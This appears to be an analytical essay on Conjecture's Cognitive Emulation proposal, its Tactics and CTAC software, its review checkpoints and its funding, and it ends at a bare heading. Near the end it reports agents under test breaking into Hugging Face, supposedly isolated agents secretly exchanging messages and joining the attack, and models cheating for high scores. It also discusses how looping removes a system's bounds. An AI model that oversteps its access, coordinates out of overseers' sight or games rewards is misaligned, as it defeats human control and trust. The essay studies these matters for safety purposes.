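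*A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* (11 April 2023) is mainly about speed. Its author asked whether a system is still human-level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours, or immediately answers an email that a busy person would leave for a week. Institutions may depend on such delays without anyone having planned it. Authoritarian governments, for example, survive partly because protests take time to grow and police can break them up while they are small. If CoEms let people organise much faster, those governments might become less stable. That could be good, but the rules of thumb people use to predict a society would no longer work. The author still thought CoEms might change society more gently than other kinds of AGI.

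When Greenberg asked what "no smarter than human" could mean, Leahy dropped the phrase, preferring to say that a CoEm solves problems the way humans do. He expected it to be superhuman in some respects, since it would not sleep or have emotional troubles. This description is clearer, but it limits how a system reasons rather than what it can achieve. A system that reasons exactly like a lawyer, only a hundred times faster, would fit the description and still fail the swap test in many offices.

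### Redirecting the system

A corrigible system lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Conjecture observed that humans are "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish". People can work hard at goals they did not start with. For example, speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game a few seconds faster, and most workers will do many kinds of task for pay. Conjecture expected a system with human-like reasoning to be just as easy to direct to a new task.

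The readers who posted the March questions thought this proved less than it seemed to, because paying someone changes what they have reason to do but often leaves their own goals as they were. They also asked how you would change the goals of a neighbour who was as clever and powerful as you. The examples of speedrunners and workers are also limited because they show people accepting a new task, which is easier than accepting being switched off.

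Conjecture planned to leave human emotions, values and desires out of a cognitive emulation (CoEm), because it thought they were largely separate from reasoning. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm is not an agent and has no personality. It does the reasoning for a human user, who supplies the will.

This fits poorly with the previous element. Conjecture had listed emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among the human constraints that laws take for granted. Prison deters people because they fear losing their freedom, but a CoEm would have nothing to lose. Leahy cited the absence of fear and mercy to explain why other AI systems would be so dangerous. The two elements are compatible only if a person makes every important decision, because the law can then deter that person.

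### One contract, drafted two ways

Conjecture did not publish a worked design in 2023. The closest it came was an example Leahy gave Greenberg, in which a user who cannot program asks for a program. GPT-4 would return code the user could not judge, while a CoEm would return the code with a causal trace, a record of each decision, the evidence for it and the reasoning that led to it. The user could open any part of the trace and ask for the reasons behind it.

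The same idea applies to a contract. Say a bakery will supply a hotel with bread, and the owner wants to cap what the bakery must pay if deliveries fail.

In the end-to-end approach, the owner describes the deal to a chatbot and gets back a six-page contract, which includes a cap of £5,000. When the owner asks why the cap is £5,000, the chatbot gives a sensible explanation, but it may give a quite different one if the owner deletes the first and asks again. As Leahy said of GPT-4, there is no reason to think that such a story describes what happened inside the network. All the choices in the contract came from Magic, and the owner can only judge the finished text.

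A CoEm might split the job up like this:

| Step | What does the work | Magic |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the owner's message into a form with the parties, price and dates | Language model | Yes |
| Correct and confirm the form | The owner | Human judgement |
| Choose the clauses and work out the cap | Ordinary code that follows a lawyer's rules | No |
| Fetch the standard wording | Ordinary code | No |
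| Reword the delivery clause for this hotel | Language model | Yes |
| Compare names, sums and dates with the form | Ordinary code | No |
| Approve the reworded clause and the whole contract | The owner and a lawyer | Human judgement |

The owner can now trace the cap. A rule sets it at a tenth of the contract's yearly value, which the form lists as £50,000, a figure taken from the owner's message. If the owner had written £50,000 over two years, the language model's misreading would be visible in the form before later steps used the figure.

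The other Magic step is harder to check. The hotel needs its bread to arrive by 5 a.m., but the language model might write that the bread must leave the bakery by then. The names, sums and dates would all match the form, so the automatic check would pass. Only someone who read the clause carefully would notice that the hotel now bears the risk of a traffic jam. The trace can show that a language model wrote the sentence, but not how the model arrived at it.

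The language model can do limited damage because it receives one clause, returns one clause and cannot send anything to the hotel. These restrictions are enough only if the model is also fairly weak. Leahy imagined an alien arriving from the future with "GPT-17" and advised against running any program it produced. A much more capable model might do harm through a single paragraph, which is why Conjecture wanted small models as well as small tasks.

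### Where the ideas came from

Conjecture did not claim to have invented these ideas. It named Chris Olah and Ought as sources of similar ideas and, with more reservation, the researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Olah's work on interpreting the insides of neural networks is an obvious forerunner of the wish to reduce Magic. Ought, a non-profit research group, built tools that break a question into smaller steps for language models, and Christiano had long worked on dividing hard problems into parts that people can check. One reader reasonably asked how a CoEm differed from Ought's approach, since the contract above could almost be an Ought project. The clearest difference is the cap on ability, because splitting up a task makes the work easier to follow but does not by itself keep the system at a human level.

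By July, Conjecture was describing cognitive emulation as the only AI architecture it knew of that both limits a system's abilities and makes it reason in ways humans can understand. This claim is about having both properties together, so it does not contradict the company's earlier, more modest statements. Nobody outside Conjecture could test it, though, because the company had not yet shown anyone the architecture.

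Another commenter thought the proposal very close to the open agency model, which Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed at about the same time. Drexler would divide a large undertaking among separate AI systems that propose plans, criticise them or carry out limited tasks, while people choose among the plans. The structure resembles a CoEm's, but Drexler relies on the separation of roles for safety, so the individual systems can be opaque and can exceed human ability at their own jobs. Conjecture also wants the reasoning inside the system to be human-like, which is a much stricter requirement. The commenter's complaint, which applied to both designs, was that dividing an AI into components does not automatically make it readable, robust or easy to redirect, and that its designers have to demonstrate those qualities for each architecture.

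### Using bounded systems to end the danger

Conjecture did not see CoEms as a permanent alternative to more powerful AI. It wanted to use them to get through what it called the acute risk period, the years in which someone might build AGI that nobody can control. CoEms would speed up research on alignment, including work on how researchers reason about the problem in the first place. Leahy hoped that they would also help people coordinate, and that their users could eventually build an aligned system that resists misuse, if such a thing is possible. All this was supposed to happen before anyone deployed the first AGI. (Some readers doubted that there was enough time, an objection that depends largely on how fast the later software developed.)

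One reader could not see how Conjecture's plan differed from building aligned AI to align AI, an idea Alfour had criticised in his debate with Christiano. Both work only if an AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes dangerous. Conjecture's answer is that the builders of a CoEm would limit its abilities by design, whereas others hope to stop in time. But one commenter suspected that the gap between an AI that can help solve alignment and one that is very dangerous is quite small. If so, there may be no level of ability at which a CoEm is both safe and good enough for the job.

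Another reader, who had heard about the plan from someone at Conjecture, turned this into a dilemma. A single human-level system working at human speed is roughly equivalent to one more hire, and one more researcher will not solve alignment. A thousand of them at a thousand times human speed might solve it, but they would form a completely different system, and the safety of a single copy would be little evidence that the whole system is safe.

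### Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

Even if no copy of a CoEm has superhuman insight, many fast copies could together do far more work than a human laboratory. Suppose each copy reasons exactly as well as a capable person, but 100 times as fast. In a year, 1,000 copies would do 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 person-years of work, which would take a laboratory of 100 people 1,000 years.

Nobody could supervise this work by reading all of it. If checking a piece of reasoning takes a tenth as long as producing it, checking everything would take 10,000 people working full time. Supervisors could sample the work or have other CoEms check it, but then no human would read most of the traces, however clear they were.

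Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm should give its user something like a thousand AGIs of ordinary human ability rather than one AGI a thousand times smarter. He said CoEms would not be able to invent any technology that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, could not have invented. Earlier in the conversation, however, he said that a thousand ruthless copies of von Neumann would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. The numbers are the same and the abilities are similar, but Leahy sees a difference in agency, because the dangerous copies pursue a goal of their own accord while a CoEm waits for a person to direct it.

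His computer example also counts against his argument. Each step in making a laptop is within someone's ability, but no single person could make one. Long chains of such steps regularly produce things that no individual could make, not even von Neumann, so the limit on what one mind can invent is a poor guide to what a thousand can invent together.

Leahy acknowledged that a user could easily remove the remaining protection. AutoGPT, a popular program at the time, ran a language model in a loop in which it wrote a plan, took a step, read the result and planned again. If someone put a CoEm in such a loop and told it to build nanotechnology, Leahy said, "you die", because the system would no longer be bounded. He also expected that breaking the safety guarantees would often make a system stronger, which gives users a reason to break them. He compared such systems to machines with a 200-page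 manual of things you must never do.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a later position paper on AGI agents, gives a more general reason for concern. It describes a general agent and its surroundings as complex systems that keep changing each other, with the agent's behaviour emerging from the interaction. If so, knowing the parts would not be enough to predict the whole. This argument does not apply directly to a CoEm that answers one request and stops, but it does apply once someone adds the loop.

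Conjecture planned to give CoEms human-like reasoning but not human values, so the safety of a large group of them would depend almost entirely on the people using them. One reader thought that even many fast CoEms would probably not want to wipe out humanity if they kept something like human values. Another correctly replied that this misread the proposal, which did not include such values.

### What secrecy left unanswered

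The most common complaint was that Conjecture had not explained how it would build any of this. One commenter asked for a concrete research path. Another guessed that the plan was to study parts of language models until they contained less and less Magic, and asked what to read. A third wrote that the post "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". The March list included requests for examples of powerful systems that people can understand, one experiment that would count as part of the programme, and an explanation of how Conjecture would reduce Magic.

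Leahy responded mainly in interviews. In April 2023, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), he discussed Magic, the demand for human-like AI, and whether training on human data produces such AI. Two months later he described the causal trace to Greenberg, explained where intuition remains, and warned about loops. These explanations make the aim much easier to understand, but he was describing what he called a hypothetical complete CoEm and did not explain how to build one. He was not fully confident that it would work as he described.

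Conjecture said in the February post that it was withholding technical details because most others were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One reader was puzzled that a company would hide a method for controlling AI. But a method for building a useful human-level system is also a method for building a powerful one, and Leahy expected some people to copy it and remove the precautions. He wanted the kind of security that nations use for their weapons.

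A CoEm is meant to be open to inspection, but under Leahy's secrecy conditions very few people could ever inspect one. According to *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, from 24 April 2023, outsiders would have to take the locked-away system's safety on trust, much as they do with black-box models. News of its existence alone might also lead others to try to build one with less care.

Conjecture also left out some things it could have discussed without revealing any code, such as whether institutions would survive faster workers, or how a limit on one system carries over to a thousand systems. The readers who wrote the March list had said they hoped for answers to such questions. Conjecture thanked external reviewers for their comments on the post, so some outsiders saw it before the public did, but it did not name them or report what they had said.

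## From proposal to software, and whether it can keep pace with general agents

Conjecture did not explain in any detail how it would build a cognitive emulation until 21 months after proposing the idea. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argued that developers should treat AI as a software problem. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs for the kind of job you could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not yet turn into ordinary code. In practice, these programs mix ordinary code with calls to a language model.

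Leahy and Alfour's main complaint was about testing. They retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. After changing a single line, a programmer has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then deal with the thousands that fail. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle's programmers can at least test one part of the code by itself, while a developer who changes a neural network can only test the whole network and look at the scores. Improving one score often lowers another, and nobody can predict which.

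Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, the version of the plan posted on the discussion site LessWrong, has five phases. Conjecture expected the phases to overlap and the plan to change.

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make cognitive software easy to write and run | Tactics, a web platform, open for alpha testing |
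| 2. Language | Build a programming language around calls to language models | CTAC available on Tactics as an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Cover many more tasks without losing track of the whole system | Some debugging tools built in-house, not released |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model harder things and know what it has learned | "Significant progress" claimed, nothing released; Empty Language Models too expensive |
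| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that reason as people do | Some work claimed, explanation postponed |

Leahy told a reader that he was most confident in the first three phases.

### Tactics and CTAC

Conjecture's researchers had spent almost two years on what they called cognitive algorithms, and had lost more time to databases, logins and servers than to bad research ideas. The Tactics platform was meant to take over that infrastructure work. A user writes a short program, called a tactic, and the platform runs it, stores its data, manages user accounts and gives it a web address so that other programs can call it. Users can also switch between language models from different companies.

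Conjecture showed how little code this needs with a one-line tactic that asks a language model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. The example shows that the platform is easy to use, but it illustrates cognitive emulation poorly, because the whole tactic is Magic and nobody can explain why the model picks a particular animal. Tactics makes it just as easy to write programs full of Magic as programs that use it sparingly, so any bound on what they can do has to come from something other than the platform.

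Some of it was supposed to come from CTAC (Cognitive TACtics), the company's own programming language. Leahy and Alfour thought people were wrong to regard alignment as an obscure branch of philosophy, since programming language designers had worked for decades on how to tell a computer what you want and get it.

CTAC takes its name and some of its ideas from Ltac, a language inside Coq. Coq is a proof assistant, a program in which a mathematician builds a proof and the computer checks it. In such systems, a tactic is a command that tries to move the proof forward. Peano Lab's *When tactics become a language* gives a compact definition from a system of the same kind:

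Tactic = (ProofState × String) → (ProofState or TacticError)

A tactic takes the current proof state and text instructions, and returns a new state or an error. Peano Lab explains that a collection of tactics becomes a language once you can run them in sequence, try alternatives, repeat them and apply them to particular goals.

Ltac attracted Conjecture because it had commands such as "try", which restores the whole proof if a tactic fails. In most languages a programmer would have to save and restore everything by hand. Conjecture wanted similar commands for working with language models. One would choose the most relevant tactic for a situation. Another would review the program's latest steps and, if something had gone wrong, pause it until a person had checked it. The company also suggested a "reflect" command, which would have a system write down thoughts about its own recent steps, and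 a "reify" command, which would turn a record of steps into a new tactic. It built a language instead of adding a library to an existing one so that it could change the interpreter, the program that runs CTAC code, whenever it needed a new command. It admitted that CTAC was still far from complete.

Coq's way of undoing failures would only partly work in CTAC. When a Coq tactic fails, it returns an error, which triggers "try" to go back. A language model that misreads an invoice returns a number that looks like any other, so a CTAC program would need an independent way to recognise the failure before it could undo it. Even then, it could not undo effects outside the program, such as a sent email or a bank payment.

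### Voyager and a library of skills

The third phase, horizontal scaling, means adding more tasks of roughly the same difficulty. Conjecture modeled it on Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials to make better tools, which let them gather rarer materials.

Voyager works in a cycle:

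1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's surroundings and possessions and proposes a task that is a little beyond what Voyager has already done.
2. Voyager finds relevant programs in its library of "skills", and GPT-4 writes a new program in JavaScript that can call on them.
3. The program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages and results, and revises the code.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If so, Voyager adds the program to the library.

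Voyager stores everything it learns in the library as code that people can read, and the neural network never changes. Conjecture named this design a "Crystalline Learning System" because the learning turns into separate, solid pieces.

According to its developers, Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents, travelled 2.3 times as far and reached some toolmaking milestones up to 15.3 times as fast. These results support the idea that a system can become more capable without a larger network. But Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the older GPT-3.5 did, so the library did not make up for a weaker model. When the developers replaced its self-chosen tasks with random ones, it found 93 per cent fewer items. Choosing its own tasks makes Voyager an autonomous agent, which Conjecture promised in 2023 not to build. Conjecture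 would have to leave the choice of tasks to people, who are slower.

Readable code can also become a mess. Conjecture found sensible skills from one run, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre". Later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A careful programmer would have written one mining skill with the ore, amount and tool as inputs. Voyager wrote these details into each program, so it would need another skill to mine six pieces of coal.

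This matters more as the library grows, because any skill may call any other. Twenty skills make 190 possible pairs, and 200 make 19,900. A person could read every skill in the larger library and still miss what two of them do together. Conjecture recognised this danger, writing that a similar system with control of a computer's keyboard and mouse would by default be "quite unsafe", with no bound on what it might learn or do. Its remedy was to limit how complicated the skills could become and to keep them readable, perhaps by having people write some of them.

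Conjecture wanted to revive old tools such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each yes-or-no decision adds 1. The fluffy-mammal tactic also scores 1, the lowest possible score, although everything interesting about it happens inside the language model. Conjecture said such measures needed improving, and for cognitive software they would have to count Magic as well as branches. The company had also built "neural debuggers", which analyse a network's internal activity to find out why a prompt went wrong, but it did not think they were ready for wider release.

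### Review before, during and after a run

Conjecture wanted people to be able to step in at three stages, because they catch different mistakes at each one. They can read the code before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or study the record of its steps afterwards.

For example, a program might read suppliers' emails, find the amount due and pay it. Someone who reads the code beforehand might notice that it sets no upper limit on payments. But nobody could tell from the code that the language model will misread "1.250 euros" in a German email, which means 1,250 euros, as 1.25 euros. A rule that pauses the program when an amount differs from the original order would catch this during the run. Without that rule, an accountant would find the mistake only in the record, after the payment. Underpaying a supplier is easy to correct. If the program had misread the bank account number instead,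 the record would show where the money went, but it would not get the money back.

This kind of checking is necessary because small error rates compound. If a program has 20 steps, and each independently works 98 per cent of the time, all 20 will work in only about 67 per cent of runs (0.98 to the power of 20). For the program to work 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

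Replacing 15 of the 20 steps with code that never fails would raise the success rate from 67 to 90 per cent. Alternatively, all 20 steps could still use a language model, with a check after each one. If the check catches nine errors in ten and someone corrects them, 0.2 per cent of steps go wrong unnoticed and about 96 per cent of runs succeed. If it catches only half the errors, the success rate is 82 per cent. A second copy of the same language model could easily be as weak a check as this, since it may misread the German email in the same way.

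Conjecture planned to automate parts of the review with AI once experts had shown how. That would save time, but the system's reliability would then also depend on the reviewing AI. Errors also compound in general agents, although a good agent can detect that something has gone wrong and try another approach.

### Deliberate teaching and Empty Language Models

A library of small programs does not suit jobs that have to be quick, or jobs that depend on style, which is hard to write as code, or on facts that should be built into the model. For these, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on selected examples, and hope that it learns the right thing. Conjecture wanted to replace this with "deliberate teaching", in which a developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether the model had learned it and how it interacted with its existing knowledge, and remove it if the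 effects were unwelcome.

This is hard with existing models because nobody knows everything they contain. Conjecture's more ambitious idea was an Empty Language Model (ELM), which would first learn only patterns, without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, so they would know what information had gone into the model and what general lessons the model had drawn from it. Conjecture called the first kind of knowledge provenance and the second cognitive provenance. An accounting model built this way might know tax law but nothing about how to manipulate people.

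Patterns and facts may not be cleanly separable. Working out what "it" refers to in "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" requires knowing that large things do not fit inside smaller ones. That knowledge could count as either a fact about the world or a pattern in language, and a model without it would be bad at English. Conjecture compared the separation to Fourier analysis, a mathematical method that splits a signal into slow and fast waves. The method works because any ordinary signal is a sum of such waves, but Conjecture did not show that a network's knowledge has a similar structure.

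Conjecture said a true ELM was too expensive for it to develop, and invited funding. One reader thought the real obstacle was a lack of theory. Leahy replied that he meant the cost literally, and that he could afford neither the computers to train a model from scratch nor a new team to do it. The reader still doubted that the work needed large experiments, and suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make some progress. Another reader could almost remove knowledge of who Michael Jordan was from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using no information about him except his name. Removing knowledge of one person from a trained model is much easier than building a model with no knowledge of anyone, but the result suggests that small experiments on the question are possible.

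In the meantime, Conjecture worked on fine-tuning. It wanted to teach a model a set of facts or instructions and predict how the model would generalise from them. The company claimed to know "how to get all the way", but also called the research highly speculative and published no results with the roadmap.

### The last phase

Leahy and Alfour said less about the final phase, cognitive emulation itself. Their best example came from mathematics. Mathematicians pass on many of their methods by word of mouth, but they have studied a few in great detail, including forcing, which they use to show that the usual axioms cannot settle certain questions. Conjecture would count turning such know-how into software that people could reuse on a large scale as a major milestone. Its explanation of what human thinking is, and how to reproduce it, would "have to wait for another day".

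A reader asked where alignment came into the plan. The roadmap did not mention, for example, researchers' worry about whether an AI will keep its goals when it modifies itself. Leahy answered that he hoped to make such problems irrelevant. If builders understand systems well enough to tell which ones they can predict, they can decide not to build the others. He also suspected that people would stop talking about an AI's "goals" once they understood the underlying mechanism, just as someone who could build an animal cell by cell would not need psychology to predict its behavior.

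The reader was not persuaded, and wrote that it is probably easy to make progress on readable systems of low ability without learning anything about the level of ability that matters. This is a fair criticism of the roadmap, because Conjecture had made the most progress on the platform and language phases, which are furthest from that level.

### After December 2024

Conjecture followed the roadmap with two tutorials, one on building a copy of the web game Infinite Craft with Tactics and one on writing a text adventure. In April 2025 these were still the newest articles on Conjecture's website. That August, Conjecture was looking for new partners on its product page, *Tactics*. It promised advantages in reliability, oversight and trust over both ordinary language models and agents, but gave no success rates or comparisons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced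 in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was coming to an end.

Conjecture may have tested its software privately, and its infohazard policy would be a reason to keep the results secret. But its public pages included no measurement of the reliability that was supposed to justify the approach. A modest test of Tactics and CTAC would have been enough, such as giving the same hundred office tasks to a CTAC program and an ordinary agent and counting the mistakes each made.

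### Hand-built structure against computing power

Even if the software had worked as planned, it might have been too weak or too slow to matter. Researchers have often tried to make AI more capable by building in human knowledge, and have often regretted it. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually outperform methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the subject.

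Chess is the standard example. CSIRO's *Will our human intuition be a match for true artificial intelligence?* explains that programmers and grandmasters together wrote the function Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. It gave each position a single score based on factors such as king safety and control of the centre. Twenty years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and became stronger than any earlier player, human or machine.

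Conjecture had compared the same two programs in 2023 and conceded that AlphaZero was both simpler and much stronger than Deep Blue. That concession may not go far enough, because even Deep Blue, its example of a hand-built system, owed much of its strength to searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton counted Deep Blue's victory as a win for computing power over human knowledge.

For a time, people working with chess programs could beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, as two amateurs with three ordinary computers did in a 2005 tournament. But Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* notes that after AlphaZero, a human partner added nothing. If office work goes the same way, keeping a person involved will eventually slow a system down without improving its work. It might still make the system safer, which was Conjecture's reason for including one.

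However, chess suits general methods unusually well, because every game ends with a clear result and a program can play millions of games and learn from them. Nobody can test a supply contract a million times, and a bad clause may do no harm for years. Hand-built checks are more useful when a good score is hard to define, as it is for contracts.

Readers of the 2023 proposal had raised the historical objection too. One thought that a CoEm would be harder to build than AGI, because it resembled the AI that people had tried to build before deep learning, with little success until they switched to Magic. Another estimated that AI modelled on the brain, which is not quite what Conjecture had proposed, would take 10 to 15 years to build, while mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. That reader thought that building it in two or three years would cost hundreds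 of millions of dollars or more, and guessed that Conjecture had a few million. A more hopeful reader recalled that a competitor had joined the race to sequence the human genome about seven years late, with a different technology, and finished at about the same time.

The comparison with older AI is too harsh in one respect. Programmers in the 1980s wrote "expert systems" entirely as rules, and those systems failed wherever experts could not put their knowledge into words. A cognitive program can leave those parts of a task to a language model, and it improves when the model does. Leahy said that nobody has a theory that predicts which problems need a neural network and which can be solved with code, and he did not expect one soon. His approach was to use as much code as possible and keep the neural parts small.

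But better models also weaken the case for splitting up the work. Suppose a new model can do the whole 20-step job in one go and gets it right 80 per cent of the time. That is better than the unchecked program's 67 per cent but worse than the carefully checked program's 96 per cent, which the customer can get only by paying for the checking. Conjecture's approach is therefore most competitive in work where mistakes are serious and people would check the results anyway, such as accounting or medicine.

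Conjecture's main reply was that understanding makes software more reliable. Its example was old programs that become too tangled for anyone to add to, which it called "software senescence". Developers who keep their code simple avoid this and can keep improving it. The relational model, a way of organising data that dates from 1969, still underlies most of the fastest databases.

By Leahy and Alfour's own account, however, this penalty does not apply to AI, because developers can make a neural network more capable without understanding it better. A company that neglects understanding will therefore not stall as an old software company does, or at least not soon enough to help its more careful rivals. If Leahy and Alfour are right about how AI differs from other software, the market will not reward Conjecture's approach as it rewarded good databases.

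Conjecture did not really expect its systems to win on ability. In July 2023, it had written that they would be less powerful than superintelligence "and this is the point". When a reader of the roadmap objected that developers often give up readability to gain ability, Leahy agreed that the choice was political and called it a problem for governance. The reader thought it was a bad idea to rely on governments here, because the line between readable and unreadable systems is fuzzy and the incentive to cross it is huge. The roadmap assumes that humanity decides not to go straight for superintelligence. Without that decision, this slower and safer technology would have to compete on ability, which Conjecture did not design it to do.

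### What general agents do now

General agents have improved a great deal since the roadmap. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that AI has already automated mathematics and will begin to do the same to AI research, making progress much faster within a year or two. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. Nobody had yet verified his claim. Conjecture took its major milestone for cognitive emulation from mathematics, a field in which general systems trained end to end have made great progress without anyone first writing down how mathematicians think.

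General agents have a less clear advantage in ordinary work, where standards of success are less clear than in mathematics or chess. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expected superintelligence by 2030, yet called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He argued that today's models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. A growing library of skills is one way for a system to learn on the job, so Conjecture was at least working on a real problem. But general agents can use the same method. Voyager, a general agent within its game, saved the programs it wrote, and a general agent at work can do the same.

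On control, events have been closer to what Conjecture feared. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No one could have read that many messages as they were sent. Conjecture's second check, review during a run, is useful only if the system stays small and slow enough for a person to follow.

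Christiano compared the incident to how an attempted AI takeover would unfold, though without the ambition to take over completely. He also said that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In his 2022 debate with Alfour, he had been almost certain that researchers could study such behaviour in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked. They have studied it, but he now thinks that none of the remedies is reliable yet. This supports Conjecture's complaint about end-to-end systems much more than its proposed alternative, which has no comparable record of success or failure.

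As a middle course, one reader of the roadmap suggested that Conjecture use its methods to build general agents that reason in readable steps, close to what other companies were already making, because these were the agents people would actually have to align. The reader thought an agent trained to follow instructions might be safe enough even if its underlying network was sometimes strange, much as a good person can have a nasty thought and not act on it. Leahy disagreed. He called cognitive emulation a "grubby engineering compromise" and thought anything less strict would need luck to work.

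### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of limit in 2025. Their Scientist AI would have one part that produces theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. It would have no goals of its own and would take no actions.

Bengio's group wanted to remove agency and leave ability uncapped, so a Scientist AI could understand the world far better than any person. It could also keep improving with more computing power, so Sutton's lesson is much less of a threat to it than to a CoEm. One proposed use is to guard other systems. When an agent suggests an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that it will cause serious harm, and a filter blocks the action if the chance is too high.

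The 2025 proposal offered a design and arguments for it, but no finished system to test. Conjecture had at least released a platform and the beginnings of a language, though neither shows that its final phase would work. The two designs also share a weakness. Leahy had warned that a CoEm would stop being bounded if someone ran it in a loop and let it act on its own plans. A user could do the same with a Scientist AI by asking which action would best serve some goal, carrying out the answer and asking again. Because nothing caps a Scientist AI's ability, the resulting agent could be far more dangerous than one made from a CoEm.

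## Investors, products and control of the company

Conjecture wanted to build AI that was slower and deliberately weaker than its rivals', so it needed someone willing to pay for that. Its founders set up a company rather than a charity and expected its products to support its research. Redwood Research, the safety group they thought closest to their own in spirit, was a non-profit.

### Why a company

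Leahy gave his reasons in Adam Shimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a public question-and-answer session that opened the day after the founding announcement. He wanted at least $10 million as soon as possible. Much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Leahy thought its funders were good at small and medium grants, but he had found that they imposed more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors. They were also reluctant to give so much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. He had not ruled out grants, and said that $200 million a year from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, two large funders, would change his strategy.

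Conjecture planned to train its own language models, which its researchers wanted for experiments anyway. Separate teams would build subscription software on them, so that product work would not take researchers away from alignment. Leahy did not intend to compete to build the strongest model. He thought existing models could support more products than anyone had time to build. Within five years, he wanted to be able to use a billion dollars to set up many research teams of three to ten people each.

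One questioner, Ethan Perez, pointed out that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to speed up the race to build AGI. Leahy answered the first concern by citing the separate product teams. On the second, he said there was room for so many products that Conjecture would not need to compete on the strength of its models.

According to Omega's anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. The backers Conjecture named included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, the investor Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, also invested, as did Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos, the cryptocurrency that Alfour's old firm had worked on. Another backer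 was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund, which depended on his money, collapsed too.

The investment firm Plural also backed Conjecture, through its partner Ian Hogarth. Plural expected alignment to become a selling point because customers would prefer the safer of two otherwise equal models. But Conjecture expected cognitive emulation to be less powerful than the alternatives, so its customers would not be choosing between otherwise equal models.

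The founders kept a supermajority of the votes. Leahy held the only board seat and would have three votes if the board ever grew. Conjecture had told its investors that the founders never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public. This arrangement protected the research from investors, but it left nobody with the power to overrule the founders. When asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity if it built AGI first, Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee that to one another. He pointed to his record and pledged to stay in control.

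Omega reported that Conjecture later tried to raise a larger round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, and that the attempt "largely failed". This is consistent with Conjecture's retrospective of November 2022, in which the founders regretted courting alignment funders for so long but did not say how much they had asked for. Omega thought the failure had pushed the company back towards ordinary venture capital and slowed its hiring in 2023.

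### Verbalize and Tactics

In early 2023, Conjecture released Verbalize, which turned speech into text. Omega found it easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper, a free model from OpenAI, although they knew of no detailed comparison. Otter.ai, Fireflies.ai and Gong already sold similar services. Omega saw no sign of commercial success, but the product had been out for only a few months.

Omega estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products in June 2023, which would be about seven people. If each cost $200,000 a year and a subscription brought in $10 a month, Conjecture would have needed nearly 12,000 subscribers to pay the product team before any of that revenue could go to research.

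Tactics, the platform for writing and running cognitive software, was a more natural product for Conjecture because its own researchers needed it. But developers could already connect language models to ordinary code with free tools such as LangChain. Conjecture's profile on the jobs site Built In London mentions close partnerships with "the world's leading Enterprises" but names none of them. In August 2025, the company was still advertising for partners on its product page.

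Omega had warned that if any such product succeeded, a competitor could copy it and use a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train equally strong models, which would make it part of the race, or buy access to other companies' models, which would help pay for the race. Tactics came closer to the second option, because users could choose among models from different companies. Conjecture was a small firm, so the sums would have been tiny, but if Tactics had become popular, some of its customers' money would have gone to the developers Conjecture wanted to stop.

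### The Omega critique

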